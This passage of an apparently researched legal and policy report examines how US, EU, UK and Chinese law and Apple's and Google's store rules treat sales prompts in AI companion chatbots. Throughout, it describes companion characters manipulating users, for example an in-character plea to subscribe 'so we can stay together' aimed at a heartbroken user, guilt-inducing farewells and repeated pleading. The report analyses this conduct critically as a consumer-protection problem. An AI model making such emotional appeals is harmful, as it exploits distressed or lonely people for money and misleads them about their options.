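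Even if chatbot output counts as speech, the First Amendment protects a sales prompt less than a story or a political argument. The government can ban misleading commercial speech. It can restrict truthful commercial speech about a lawful product if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no broader than necessary. Courts are more tolerant of rules that require a company to disclose plain facts, so a requirement to state the reset time should be easier to defend than a ban on offers.

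Under this test, the in-character appeal is easier to restrict than the plain notice because it leaves out the reset time and implies something false. A state that banned even the plain notice during a distressing conversation would suppress accurate information about a legal service. It would have to show that the ban prevents real harm, and no experiment has yet shown that distress makes chatbot users buy subscriptions they later regret. A rule that postponed promotion but left the subscription available in the settings would be more likely to pass.

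Utah's restriction on using conversations to target advertisements faces a different objection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketing while allowing many other uses of the same data. Chatbot companies could make the same objection to Utah's law. The state could answer that what people disclose about their own mental health in something like a therapy session is more private than a doctor's prescribing habits, and that its law also restricts the sale and sharing of that information.

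Washington State can argue that its law regulates a selling tactic used on children and leaves characters free to discuss almost any subject. Companies might reply that the law also covers fiction, because a story about a lonely ghost could include a line about feeling abandoned when the reader leaves. The clause on spending is easier to defend than the one on simulated feelings because it applies only when the bot asks for something of value.

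Companies might also invoke Section 230, as Match did against the FTC. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that Section 230 does not apply because Character.AI's own model produced the chats. That argument should be at least as strong for a sales pitch, because it serves the company's business.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which would prevent states from enforcing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation to set a national standard and override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the states' laws stay in force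 unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow different rules in every state. Connecticut also passed a law in 2026, SB 5, and each new statute can define companion chatbots differently and require reminders on a different schedule. Small developers may find it harder to keep track of these laws than large companies, which can pay lawyers to do it. Chatbots also operate across state lines, so one state's rule can affect a product nationwide.

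Opponents respond that Congress would be removing protections without agreeing on a replacement. States have long enforced consumer protection law, and they can try different approaches while the evidence is still uncertain. Some of these rules also cost little to comply with. A company that stopped its characters from asking anyone for money to save a relationship would satisfy Washington State's spending clause and not need a separate version for each state.

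Support for state action on AI does not divide neatly by party. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. A Republican president, however, is leading the effort to limit state AI laws.

The 2025 order's legislative proposal would leave state child safety laws in place. Such an exception would probably preserve Washington's ban on relationship-based sales pitches to minors, but it might not preserve the duties toward adults in New York's law or Utah's limits on advertising in mental health chatbots. General consumer protection acts might survive because they apply to every business, though that would depend on how Congress worded the law. An adult who received the in-character sales appeal could then have only general consumer protection law to rely on.

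## How do the EU, the UK and China treat it?

EU consumer law lists timing and the exploitation of a customer's misfortune among the factors that can make a sales approach unlawful. The woman whose partner has left her therefore has an argument in Europe that is mostly unavailable under US law, even if the offer is entirely true. The UK inherited the EU rules and has since rewritten them. China regulates humanlike chatbots directly, including the dependence they can create.

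### The directive on unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law on how companies may sell to consumers. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive applies to any company that targets people in the EU, even one based elsewhere, such as the American maker of a companion app.

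The directive prohibits misleading practices, which include leaving out information that people need, and aggressive ones. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on someone in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. It does not require force or threats. Authorities and courts must consider:

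- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the approach
- threatening or abusive language
- the exploitation of a serious misfortune or circumstance that the company knows about and that impairs the consumer's judgment
- unreasonable obstacles to exercising a right, such as ending a contract
- threats of illegal action

In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case against the Italian lender Compass Banca, that the average consumer can still have cognitive biases. When a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the company could have foreseen this, authorities apply a stricter test based on an average member of that group. Someone whose partner left them this evening fits none of those categories, but the factor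 about misfortune can still help them because it concerns what has happened to the individual customer.

### How the two prompts fare under the directive

The plain limit notice is probably lawful because it gives the user the facts she needs without pressuring her, and bad timing alone is not undue influence.

The telecoms company Orange Polska sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. In 2019, the EU Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself if customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive if, for example, the courier warned that later terms would be worse or that he might get a bad evaluation if the customer refused. The in-character sales appeal is much like the warning about the evaluation, since the character suggests that a refusal will hurt it.

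The appeal also refers to the user's misfortune. "Not when you're hurting like this" suggests that the software took account of her message about the breakup. The company could reply that no employee knew, and courts have not settled whether a company is aware of a message because its model processed it. That defense would be awkward for a company that advertises its companion as "emotionally aware", as Paradot did. A court would also have to decide whether a breakup is serious enough to impair judgment, which seems easier to argue if the appeal came the same night than if it came a month later.

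A truthful offer that a company deliberately times is a harder case. Suppose a company's software detects that a user is writing about a breakup and shows her the plain notice at that moment because heartbroken people buy more. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive discusses a similar example, in which a company learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements. The guidance does not bind courts, but it shows how the Commission interprets the law.

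| Situation | US federal law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Quota happens to run out on a bad night; plain notice | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Software times a plain offer to a breakup | Hard to challenge without proof of substantial injury | Open to challenge as exploitation of a known misfortune |
| In-character sales appeal | Open to challenge, mainly for what it implies about waiting | Open to challenge as misleading and as aggressive |

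EU authorities have an advantage in the second case because they do not have to prove substantial injury. They need to show that the practice was likely to cause a purchase the user would not otherwise have made. This may still be difficult because no experiment has tested whether distress makes chatbot users more likely to buy.

Enforcement is a further weakness. The 2026 report on AI companions by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC says the directive lacks force online because of its "outdated paradigm" and notes that enforcement is divided among national authorities. It cites the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Replika's owner in May 2025, but the fine concerned the legal basis for using people's data and inadequate age checks, not sales.

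Another EU law, the Consumer Rights Directive, may be more useful to someone who regrets subscribing. It generally gives online customers 14 days to withdraw from a contract without giving a reason, so the woman would not need to prove that anyone had exploited her. If she paid €9.99 for a 30-day subscription and withdrew after three days, she might owe about €1 for the time she had used. Since June 2026, companies have had to provide an online withdrawal function. However, buyers can waive the right to withdraw when a company supplies digital content immediately.

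### In-app currency and *Star Stable*

In March 2025, the EU's network of national consumer authorities published principles on how existing law applies to in-game currency. Companies should:

- show what an item costs in real money
- avoid exchange systems that hide the price
- avoid making players buy more currency than they need
- let buyers return unspent currency within 14 days
- design games with players' vulnerabilities in mind

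The principles are not binding and concern video games, but the laws they interpret cover any company that sells to consumers, including companies that run companion apps. An app would go against the principles if it sold coins only in packs that left buyers with an unusable remainder, even if it displayed every price clearly.

At the same time, the network announced an action against Star Stable Entertainment, a Swedish company whose online horse-riding game, *Star Stable*, is popular with children. The authorities were concerned that the company directly urged children to buy in its advertisements, pressured them with time-limited offers, and gave unclear information about the in-game currency. They also questioned whether influencers disclosed that they were advertising. They gave the company a month to respond and propose changes.

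The case shows that European authorities think existing consumer law covers pressure and confusing currencies. It is a weaker guide to how they would treat selling to distressed adults, because the directive's specific ban on direct appeals to buy advertised products concerns appeals to children.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation and exploitation since February 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

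| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behavior | Aims to distort behavior materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Aims to distort behavior materially, or does so |
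| Resulting decision | One the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The in-character appeal could meet most of the requirements for manipulation. It suggests that the relationship depends on payment, and a user who believed this could not make an informed decision. It may be hard to show that the manipulation was done "purposefully" if the model produced the line without instructions. The company would find it much harder to call the line accidental if it had tested several versions and kept the one that sold most.

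The ban on exploitation would probably not protect the woman. Her breakup has nothing to do with age or disability, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret a "specific social or economic situation" as something like poverty. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it could still count as manipulation. The exploitation ban would apply more easily to a bot that used the same appeal on a 13-year-old, if the harm were serious enough.

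That threshold is the main obstacle to applying the rule to monetization prompts. One unwanted charge of €9.99 is unlikely to be significant harm. The guidelines include psychological and financial harm and allow authorities to consider how harms combine, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. The harm might qualify if someone who could not stop spent thousands of euros, or if severe dependence made a person suicidal. In either case, an authority would still have to connect the harm to the manipulative technique.

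SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, and they want the Act to recognize emotional dependence and manipulation without requiring physical harm. The Act's introductory text already mentions psychological health, so physical injury is not a formal requirement. But dependence develops gradually, and a user may have been lonely before installing the app, so it is hard to prove how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

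No authority appears to have announced an Article 5 penalty against a companion app. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

### What the Digital Services Act leaves out

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It might seem to cover a subscription screen with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X".

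But the rule covers only online platforms, which are services that store what users provide and make it public. A private conversation with Replika doesn't fit that definition. An app with a public catalog of user-made characters, such as Linky, could be a platform at least in part, though Article 25 exempts most small companies.

Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law. Most prompts that ask a consumer to buy something fall under the directive, so Article 25 adds little even for a companion app that counts as a platform.

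### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, to close this gap. The regulation would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keep its main rules and add new ones for digital products. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The proposed rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

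#### Vulnerability and manipulation

The proposal would extend the test for vulnerable consumers to people affected by a serious misfortune or circumstance that impairs their judgment. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this wording comes from the existing rule on aggressive practices. A regulator could then judge an offer from the perspective of a recently bereaved or abandoned user without first showing that the offer was aggressive.

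Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the digital rights group EDRi, is more critical of how the proposal treats vulnerability. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can also change how someone responds to sales pressure. These everyday states might not be serious enough to meet the new test.

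Article 10 would prohibit deceptive or manipulative interfaces for every company that sells to consumers online, whether or not it runs a platform. An annex would list ten designs that are always unlawful. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, describes them. Several resemble things that companion apps do:

| Banned design in the leaked draft | Possible example in a companion app |
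|---|---|
| Falsely implying that the user has no alternative | The in-character appeal, which leaves out the free messages at 6:00 a.m. |
| Repeatedly asking users to change a decision | A character that keeps pleading after the user has declined to subscribe |
| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | A button labeled "No, leave her alone tonight" |
| Faking a notification that someone has made contact | A notification that makes an AI character look like a real person |

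A regulator would not have to prove that a listed design had harmed anyone. The list would also be quicker to update than the current directive, because the Commission could add designs without proposing a new law.

#### An off switch for a relationship

Article 17 would require companies to let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions" among them. According to Eastmoney, the draft covered AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage continued use.

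Sibony and her co-authors note that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A character's plea to stay could therefore be unfair even if it didn't mention money. This would make the farewell messages De Freitas measured much easier to challenge.

It is less clear what the switch would do in a companion app, where people pay for a simulated relationship. A narrow version could stop guilt-inducing farewells, streaks and unprompted messages while leaving the character affectionate. A broader version might make the character behave like an ordinary assistant, which few subscribers would choose. Companies would have an incentive to offer only the broad version and then point out that hardly anyone used it.

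The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected this, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and users' experience. In its consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in system. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the chosen approach to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves. The gambling trial in Finland gives her concern some support, since prompting people to set deposit limits did not noticeably reduce their losses. Someone who can't stop talking to a companion at four in the morning may also be unlikely to open the settings and turn the features off.

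#### Targeted offers and in-app currency

The proposal does less to restrict offers timed to a user's mood. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerability. The proposed Article 12 is narrower. It prohibits advertising based on profiling when the company is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive categories of data such as health information.

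An offer based on a user's depression might therefore break this rule. One based on her breakup might not, because a breakup is not health data, but it would still be subject to the general rules on vulnerability and pressure. Article 13 would also restrict personalized prices that are likely to harm people the company knows to be vulnerable. Neither article would require companies to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. Chatbot companies may already have plenty of data, but a company that avoids analyzing it could say it did not know a user was vulnerable.

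Companies would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a paid in-app currency. These currencies would be off for minors unless a parent approved. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), companies would also have to disclose the odds in paid loot boxes, stop selling them to under-18s and let everyone else turn them off. Linky's card draws could be covered, depending on the final definition of a loot box. Subscription rules would require active consent before a free trial becomes a paid plan, reminders before renewal and an online cancellation button.

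The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue in large cross-border cases. It estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion in losses a year, including the value of wasted time, and Eastmoney puts the continuing cost to businesses at €678 million a year. These estimates cover digital commerce as a whole, so they are little help in judging whether the rules would be worthwhile for companion apps.

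#### Separate rules for minors

A separate proposal from September 2026, the KIDS Act, addresses companions more directly. It would require chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these chatbots could not use a minor's earlier conversations in later ones except where necessary for safety.

The limit on memory would remove a feature that companion apps charge for. But Roeingh warns that memory can also protect users, for example when a child mentioned suicide the previous evening. He also doubts that companies can predict when attachment will become dependence. The proposal would not protect adults.

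### BEUC's proposals and the objections

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI for their report. Besides the change to the AI Act, the report recommended age verification and limits on emotionally manipulative conversations with minors. It also recommended that the Digital Fairness Act ban addictive features and exploitative personalization, and stop AI from impersonating licensed professionals such as therapists. Finally, it recommended that the EU make it easier for people to prove a claim and get compensation for psychological harm, including through group lawsuits.

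The Commission adopted only part of this approach. The proposed act would not ban addictive features but would let users turn them off, and it omits the general ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability. BEUC still broadly welcomed the proposal. Agustín Reyna called it a "much-needed tool" for helping consumers control their time and spending (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*).

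The compensation proposal would matter most to people already harmed. A user currently has to prove that a chatbot caused her dependence, although the company holds the conversations, purchase records and records of any experiments. Easing the burden of proof would reduce that imbalance. It could also make companies pay for distress that did not begin with their chatbots, and encourage them to exclude users who mention mental health problems.

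Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at the American think tank ITIF, objected to the whole category of addictive design in response to the Commission's proposal (ITIF, 2026). He said that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction. He also argued that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

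The criticism that "excessive" is vague has merit, because a long conversation may simply be enjoyable. But a regulator can object to a misleading threat of separation or a hidden price without a clinical diagnosis. The criticism applies more strongly to Article 17 than to the rules on manipulative interfaces and in-app currency.

Governments and companies may still weaken the text. In October 2026, Germany objected that the Commission had not shown why a regulation should replace the directive. Earlier that year, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) accused large technology companies of lobbying to protect their business models from the act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first to use "addictive design" in the operative part of an EU law, so negotiators have little legal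 history to guide them on the term.

### The United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of the EU rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair commercial practices took effect on April 6, 2025. The Act keeps the bans on misleading and aggressive practices, including undue influence, so it would probably treat the two test prompts much as the directive does.

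The British act already covers people who are vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. The woman's breakup therefore fits its definition more clearly than it fits the current EU test for vulnerable groups. But unlike the British gambling rules, the act does not require companies to look for signs that a customer is in trouble.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has broken consumer protection law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue without first going to court. Its first investigations under these powers concerned practices such as hidden fees and misleading time limits, which are easier to prove than emotional pressure.

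The act's subscription rules have a separate timetable. The government planned to introduce them in spring 2026, then postponed them until at least that autumn. The rules require clear information before purchase, regular reminders and a simple way to cancel. Customers also get a 14-day cooling-off period at the start, and another when a free trial becomes a paid plan or a subscription renews for a year or more.

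The first cooling-off period would help someone who subscribed while upset and regretted it the next day. It would do less for an attached user afraid of losing her companion, because she may feel the same way two weeks later. An ordinary monthly renewal would not give her another chance to claim a refund.

### China

China's rules come closest to a law written for this problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on humanlike AI interaction in December 2025. It issued the final version with other agencies in April 2026, which took effect on July 15. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and communicate emotionally with users, so companion apps are an obvious target.

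The draft prohibited providers from using manipulation or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. These clauses protected adults as well as minors, whereas Washington State's ban on asking for money to preserve a relationship covers only minors.

The in-character sales appeal closely fits the description of an emotional trap. A Chinese regulator applying that clause would not need to find a false statement or a large financial loss. The company could argue that $9.99 for a month of conversation is a reasonable purchase, and the draft did not define an unreasonable purchase. The plain limit notice would be much easier to defend because it doesn't use the relationship to sell.

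The draft had no general limit on adult spending. It dealt with spending most directly in its rules for minors, which required controls that let guardians block purchases. An adult who bought message packs every night would therefore have to rely on the broader clauses about dependence and manipulation.

Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. That is an hour sooner than in California or New York, but a user who sent a message every two minutes would still see the sales prompt 20 minutes before the reminder. The draft also required companion services to let users leave easily and not stop them from ending a conversation. That requirement would apply more directly to a bot that ignored a goodbye or pretended to hold the user back than to a sales prompt.

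The draft's most demanding duty was to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they showed extreme distress or signs of addiction. A provider could use these assessments to stop promoting subscriptions to those users, but it could also use them to identify when those users were most likely to pay. The draft restricted the use of conversations to train models, but that would not necessarily stop a company from using conversations to time an offer. The main protection would then be the clause on inducing unreasonable decisions, and a regulator enforcing it would need access to the company's rules for showing offers.

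## What do the app stores require?

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can install, so their rules apply to companion apps in nearly every country. Either company can remove an app without proving that a sales prompt injured anyone. Both ban manipulative selling in general terms, but their detailed rules cover how an offer looks. Neither Apple's guidelines nor Google's subscription policy has a rule that depends on the user's emotional state.

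### Rules on how an offer looks

The table compares the February 6, 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* with Google's *Subscriptions* policy. Apple revised its guidelines again in the autumn. According to Apple's developer announcements page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, those changes mainly concerned hidden features and nonconsensual sexual images. The only change to the payment rules was about links to outside payment pages.

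| Subject | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription terms | 3.1.2(c): describe clearly what the user will get for the price before asking her to subscribe | State the price, billing period, renewal terms and whether the app works without a subscription |
| In-app currency | 3.1.1: currency that users have bought may not expire | Developers may not disguise a one-time sale of currency as a subscription |
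| Saying no | 2.5.18: full-screen ads need a close button that people can easily see and press | Subscription offers need a clearly visible way to dismiss them |
| Manipulation | 3.1.2(a) and 5.6: no tricking people into subscribing, and no "manipulative practices" | No "deceptive or manipulative purchase experiences" |

Apple's rule 3.1.1 also requires apps that sell random items, such as Linky's card draws, to disclose the odds before the purchase. Google has had a similar requirement since 2019.

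Some of the practices that Rauh and colleagues recorded on Android phones would probably break Apple's rules if the iPhone versions of the apps did the same. HiWaifu's full-screen video, which users can't skip, would conflict with rule 2.5.18. Linky and Paradot give users coins for switching on notifications, and rule 5.1.2(i) bars apps from requiring users to do that to receive "monetary or other compensation".

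Both companies also have rules for AI. Under rule 4.7, Apple holds developers responsible for the chatbots in their apps and requires a way to filter and report objectionable material. Google introduced a policy in 2024 that requires apps to let users report offensive AI-generated content. These rules mostly cover harmful content, and most filters would not flag a politely worded purchase prompt.

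Apple recently began treating companion apps as a separate category. Since November 16, 2026, its age-rating questionnaire has asked developers whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps that do are rated 18+, and every developer must answer by January 12, 2027. The rating should make it easier for parents to block these apps. But an app that markets its character as a friend could receive a lower rating and still have the character make sales appeals, and the rating does not protect adults.

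### Rules on when an offer may appear

The app stores' rules on timing mainly set out what a developer must do before a sale. A developer must explain a subscription before asking for money and disclose the odds before selling a random item. Apple's rule 4.5.4 bars promotional notifications unless the user has agreed to receive them. Apps in Apple's Kids Category must keep purchases behind a parental gate, a task meant to stop young children from reaching them.

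Apple's Rule 1.1.7 bars "harmful concepts" that seek to profit from public events such as wars, terrorist attacks or epidemics. The rule does not cover personal misfortune, so an app that sold subscriptions to people whose partners had just left them would not break it.

Apple's Rule 2.5.18 comes closer to covering these prompts, because it prohibits targeting ads with sensitive data such as medical information. It might stop an app from using a user's depression to choose an ad. But Apple wrote the rule for display advertising, so it probably doesn't cover a company's own upgrade offer. It also may not apply when a user is upset about a breakup, since a breakup is not medical data.

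### How the two prompts fare

The plain limit notice meets both companies' requirements. It states the price and the renewal, and it tells the user that she can continue for free in the morning.

The in-character sales appeal would probably break Google's policy even if its tone were acceptable. Under that policy, an in-app promotion is a violation if it does not clearly show that users can access content without subscribing, when they can. The appeal leaves out both this option and the subscription's renewal. Under Apple's rule 3.1.2(c), "so we can stay together" is also a poor description of what $9.99 buys.

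A developer could fix these faults by having the character mention the renewal and the free messages at six. The stores would then have to rely on their general bans on manipulation. Under Apple's rule 5.6, apps "should never prey on users", which seems to cover an appeal to a woman whose partner has just left her. But Apple does not define preying, and neither company lists an emotional plea as an example of a violation. Google's examples all concern layout and terms, such as a hidden dismiss button or a trial offer that does not mention the later charge.

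A broad rule still gives the stores more freedom than a government has. Either company could at any time ban characters from asking users, adults as well as children, for money to preserve a relationship. Because the companies are private, their ban would not face the First Amendment objections that a state law would.

### Refunds, cancellation and parental controls

Buying through a store gives the user some protection after the sale. *Building user trust through more transparent subscriptions* (Ying, 2020) describes Google's subscriptions center, where users can manage all their subscriptions in one place. Apple has a similar page. The main advantage for someone attached to a companion chatbot is that she can cancel there without opening the app, so the character cannot plead with her.

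Google also requires developers to include an easy online way to cancel in their apps, such as a link in the account settings. Four of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe, which suggests that Google does not enforce this rule strictly.

Under Google's general policy, a user who cancels a subscription keeps it until the end of the billing period and gets no refund for that period, although some countries' laws require a partial one. If the woman in the example cancelled the next morning, she would normally still have paid $9.99 for the month. She could ask for a refund, but the store's rules would not automatically entitle her to one. On the App Store, refund requests can also help other users, because Apple treats an excessive number of them as a sign that an app is failing its customers (rule 5.6.4).

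In the spring of 2026, Apple introduced monthly subscriptions with a 12-month commitment everywhere except the United States and Singapore. Subscribers can cancel at any time, but they must still make the remaining payments. At $9.99 a month, a user who subscribed while upset would owe $119.88 over the year, unless local law let them withdraw. Apple shows subscribers how many payments remain and emails them before a renewal.

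Parents have stronger controls because both stores let them require approval for a child's purchases. Since June 2026, Texas law has required parental consent for in-app purchases by minors with new Apple accounts. A parent asked to approve a purchase can see what the child wants to buy, but probably not what the character wrote to persuade the child.

### What changes when payment moves to the web

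Many of these protections depend on the store handling the payment. Epic Games won an order requiring Apple to let developers direct users to other payment methods. In the United States, an app can now include a button that opens the company's own payment page. A companion character could presumably send the link in the chat.

Apple is still litigating what it may charge for such purchases. A federal court held Apple in contempt for the commissions it imposed on them, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's challenge (Law360, *Apple Gets Get High Court Review Of Epic Case Sanctions*). Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). Meanwhile, it has proposed a 15 percent commission (Law360, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After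 24 Hours*). Spotify, Microsoft and a coalition led by Utah want the Court to uphold the contempt ruling (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

Developers want to take payments outside the app stores because it is cheaper. At the usual 30 percent commission, Apple keeps about $3 of a $9.99 subscription. Developers could pass some of the savings on to users as lower prices.

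A user who pays on the web must ask the companion company for a refund. Her subscription also does not appear in the app store's list of subscriptions, so she has one less place to notice it if she forgets about it. Parental approval through the store may not apply either, although Apple has promised child safety protections for alternative payments in the European Union. Apple also no longer sees the refund requests, which are among the few signals it has that an app's sales methods are upsetting people.

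Consumer protection law and some store rules still apply on the web. Rule 5.6, for example, covers manipulative practices "within or outside of the app". Paying on the web can take longer than confirming a purchase with a fingerprint, which might give an upset user time to reconsider.

### How a reviewer could miss the pitch

Apple says its experts review every app in its store. It also says that last year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. It does not give figures for companion apps or for apps rejected over manipulative sales.

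App reviewers can easily check a subscription screen because it looks the same each time, but a sales pitch within a chatbot conversation is harder to find. Developers give Apple a demonstration account with full access to the app, and that account may never reach a usage limit or trigger an upgrade offer. Even with a free account, a reviewer would have to use up the quota while writing about something painful to see what the chatbot offers a distressed user.

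The pitch might also be rare. If a model makes an improper pitch in one of every 200 conversations, a reviewer who holds ten conversations has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it. If users have 100,000 conversations a day, about 500 of them will include the pitch.

A company can also change its model or instructions on its own servers after Apple has approved the app. Apple's new rule 2.5.19 addresses apps that misrepresent what they do during review and change afterwards. It would cover a developer who secretly switched on a sales script after approval. It fits less well when a routine model update makes a character more likely to plead, because the developer may not know that the character's behavior has changed.

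The fixed screens are a better test of whether the stores enforce their rules. Google lists a hard-to-see dismiss button as an example of a violation, but Rauh and colleagues found tiny close buttons in popular apps on Google Play. Google may have judged these buttons visible enough, or may not have checked.

### The commission

The stores earn money from the sales they police. If an emotional appeal produced 20,000 extra subscriptions at $9.99, the store would earn almost $60,000 in the first month from a 30 percent commission, and it would lose that income by stopping the appeal.

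Commissions from companion apps alone are a weak incentive. A 30 percent share of the apps' $150 million in revenue for the first quarter of 2026 would have given Apple and Google at most $45 million. Apple's services business brings in more than $100 billion a year, and a scandal over an app that preyed on grieving people could cost the company more than it earns in commissions from these apps. Games create a larger conflict of interest. They earn far more and use many of the same techniques, so a strict rule on selling to people who can't stop would be hard to confine to chatbots.

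Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, has daily usage limits, and Apple plans to sell expanded access. Apple would then have a more direct interest in any rule it wrote about offers made at a usage limit, because the rule would, at least in principle, cover its own product too.

### The lawsuits over casino-style apps

Users of casino-style apps have been trying since 2020 to hold Apple, Google and Meta responsible for the payments they process. The apps resemble chatbots with usage limits in that players get some virtual chips for free and can wait for more or buy them when they run out. Players can never exchange chips for money. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In Re* (2025), one plaintiff estimates that he spent $220,000, and several report playing at least thirty hours a week.

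The plaintiffs argue that the apps are illegal gambling under state law and that the app store companies share responsibility because they handle the payments and take a commission. ZwillGen's *California Says No Dice* puts the standard commission at around 30 percent. The companies invoke Section 230, as Match did against the FTC, arguing that the claims treat them as publishers of other people's content.

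Judge Edward Davila ruled on September 30, 2025, that Section 230 did not block the claims. He found that the duty the plaintiffs wanted to impose did not come from the companies' role as publishers and would not force them to monitor other people's content. Apple (2026) quotes him in its appeal brief as saying that payment processing "is not an act of publishing" but "generic business activity". He also reasoned that Apple could comply without inspecting any app if it stopped processing in-app payments altogether.

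The plaintiffs nevertheless lost most of their case on other grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reports. The only claims against Apple that survived were under the consumer protection laws of seven states. Davila allowed an immediate appeal on Section 230.

Apple argues in its Ninth Circuit brief that publishers and bookstores have always collected money for a work, kept a share and passed on the rest. It also argues that it would have to examine millions of apps under the laws of 50 states to know which payments were legal. Davila's answer on monitoring looks vulnerable, since few companies would see giving up all in-app payments as a realistic way to comply.

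The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group unrelated to Epic Games, supports the plaintiffs. EPIC's *In re* argues that Section 230 applies only if the duty behind a claim both requires monitoring and comes from the company's role as a publisher. Davila read the precedents as granting immunity when either condition is met. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with EPIC, the plaintiffs could win this point even if the judges think Apple would have to monitor apps. The latest filing EPIC lists is from July 2026, and the appeal appears to be undecided.

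A California judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe despite cryptocurrency scam apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims, but the plaintiffs may try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Amazon reached a tentative settlement over casino-style apps, and developers complained that Amazon would pay only $2.5 million while they faced $140 million (Law360's *Amazon's Deal To End Gambling Suit Draws App Makers' Ire*), a sum few makers of companion apps could afford.

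### What the casino cases could mean for companion apps

Even if the plaintiffs win, their argument will be hard to use against companion apps. They contend that selling chips for simulated slot machines is illegal in some states, so a store could identify the forbidden payments from what an app sells. A subscription to a companion is legal. If a character's plea made a particular sale unlawful, the store would have to read the conversation to find out, because it would see the same $9.99 payment after either of the two test prompts. Apple's objection about monitoring would be much stronger in that case, and few users would want Apple to read their chats. Linky's slot machines are closer to the casino apps, although no court appears to have decided whether they count as gambling.

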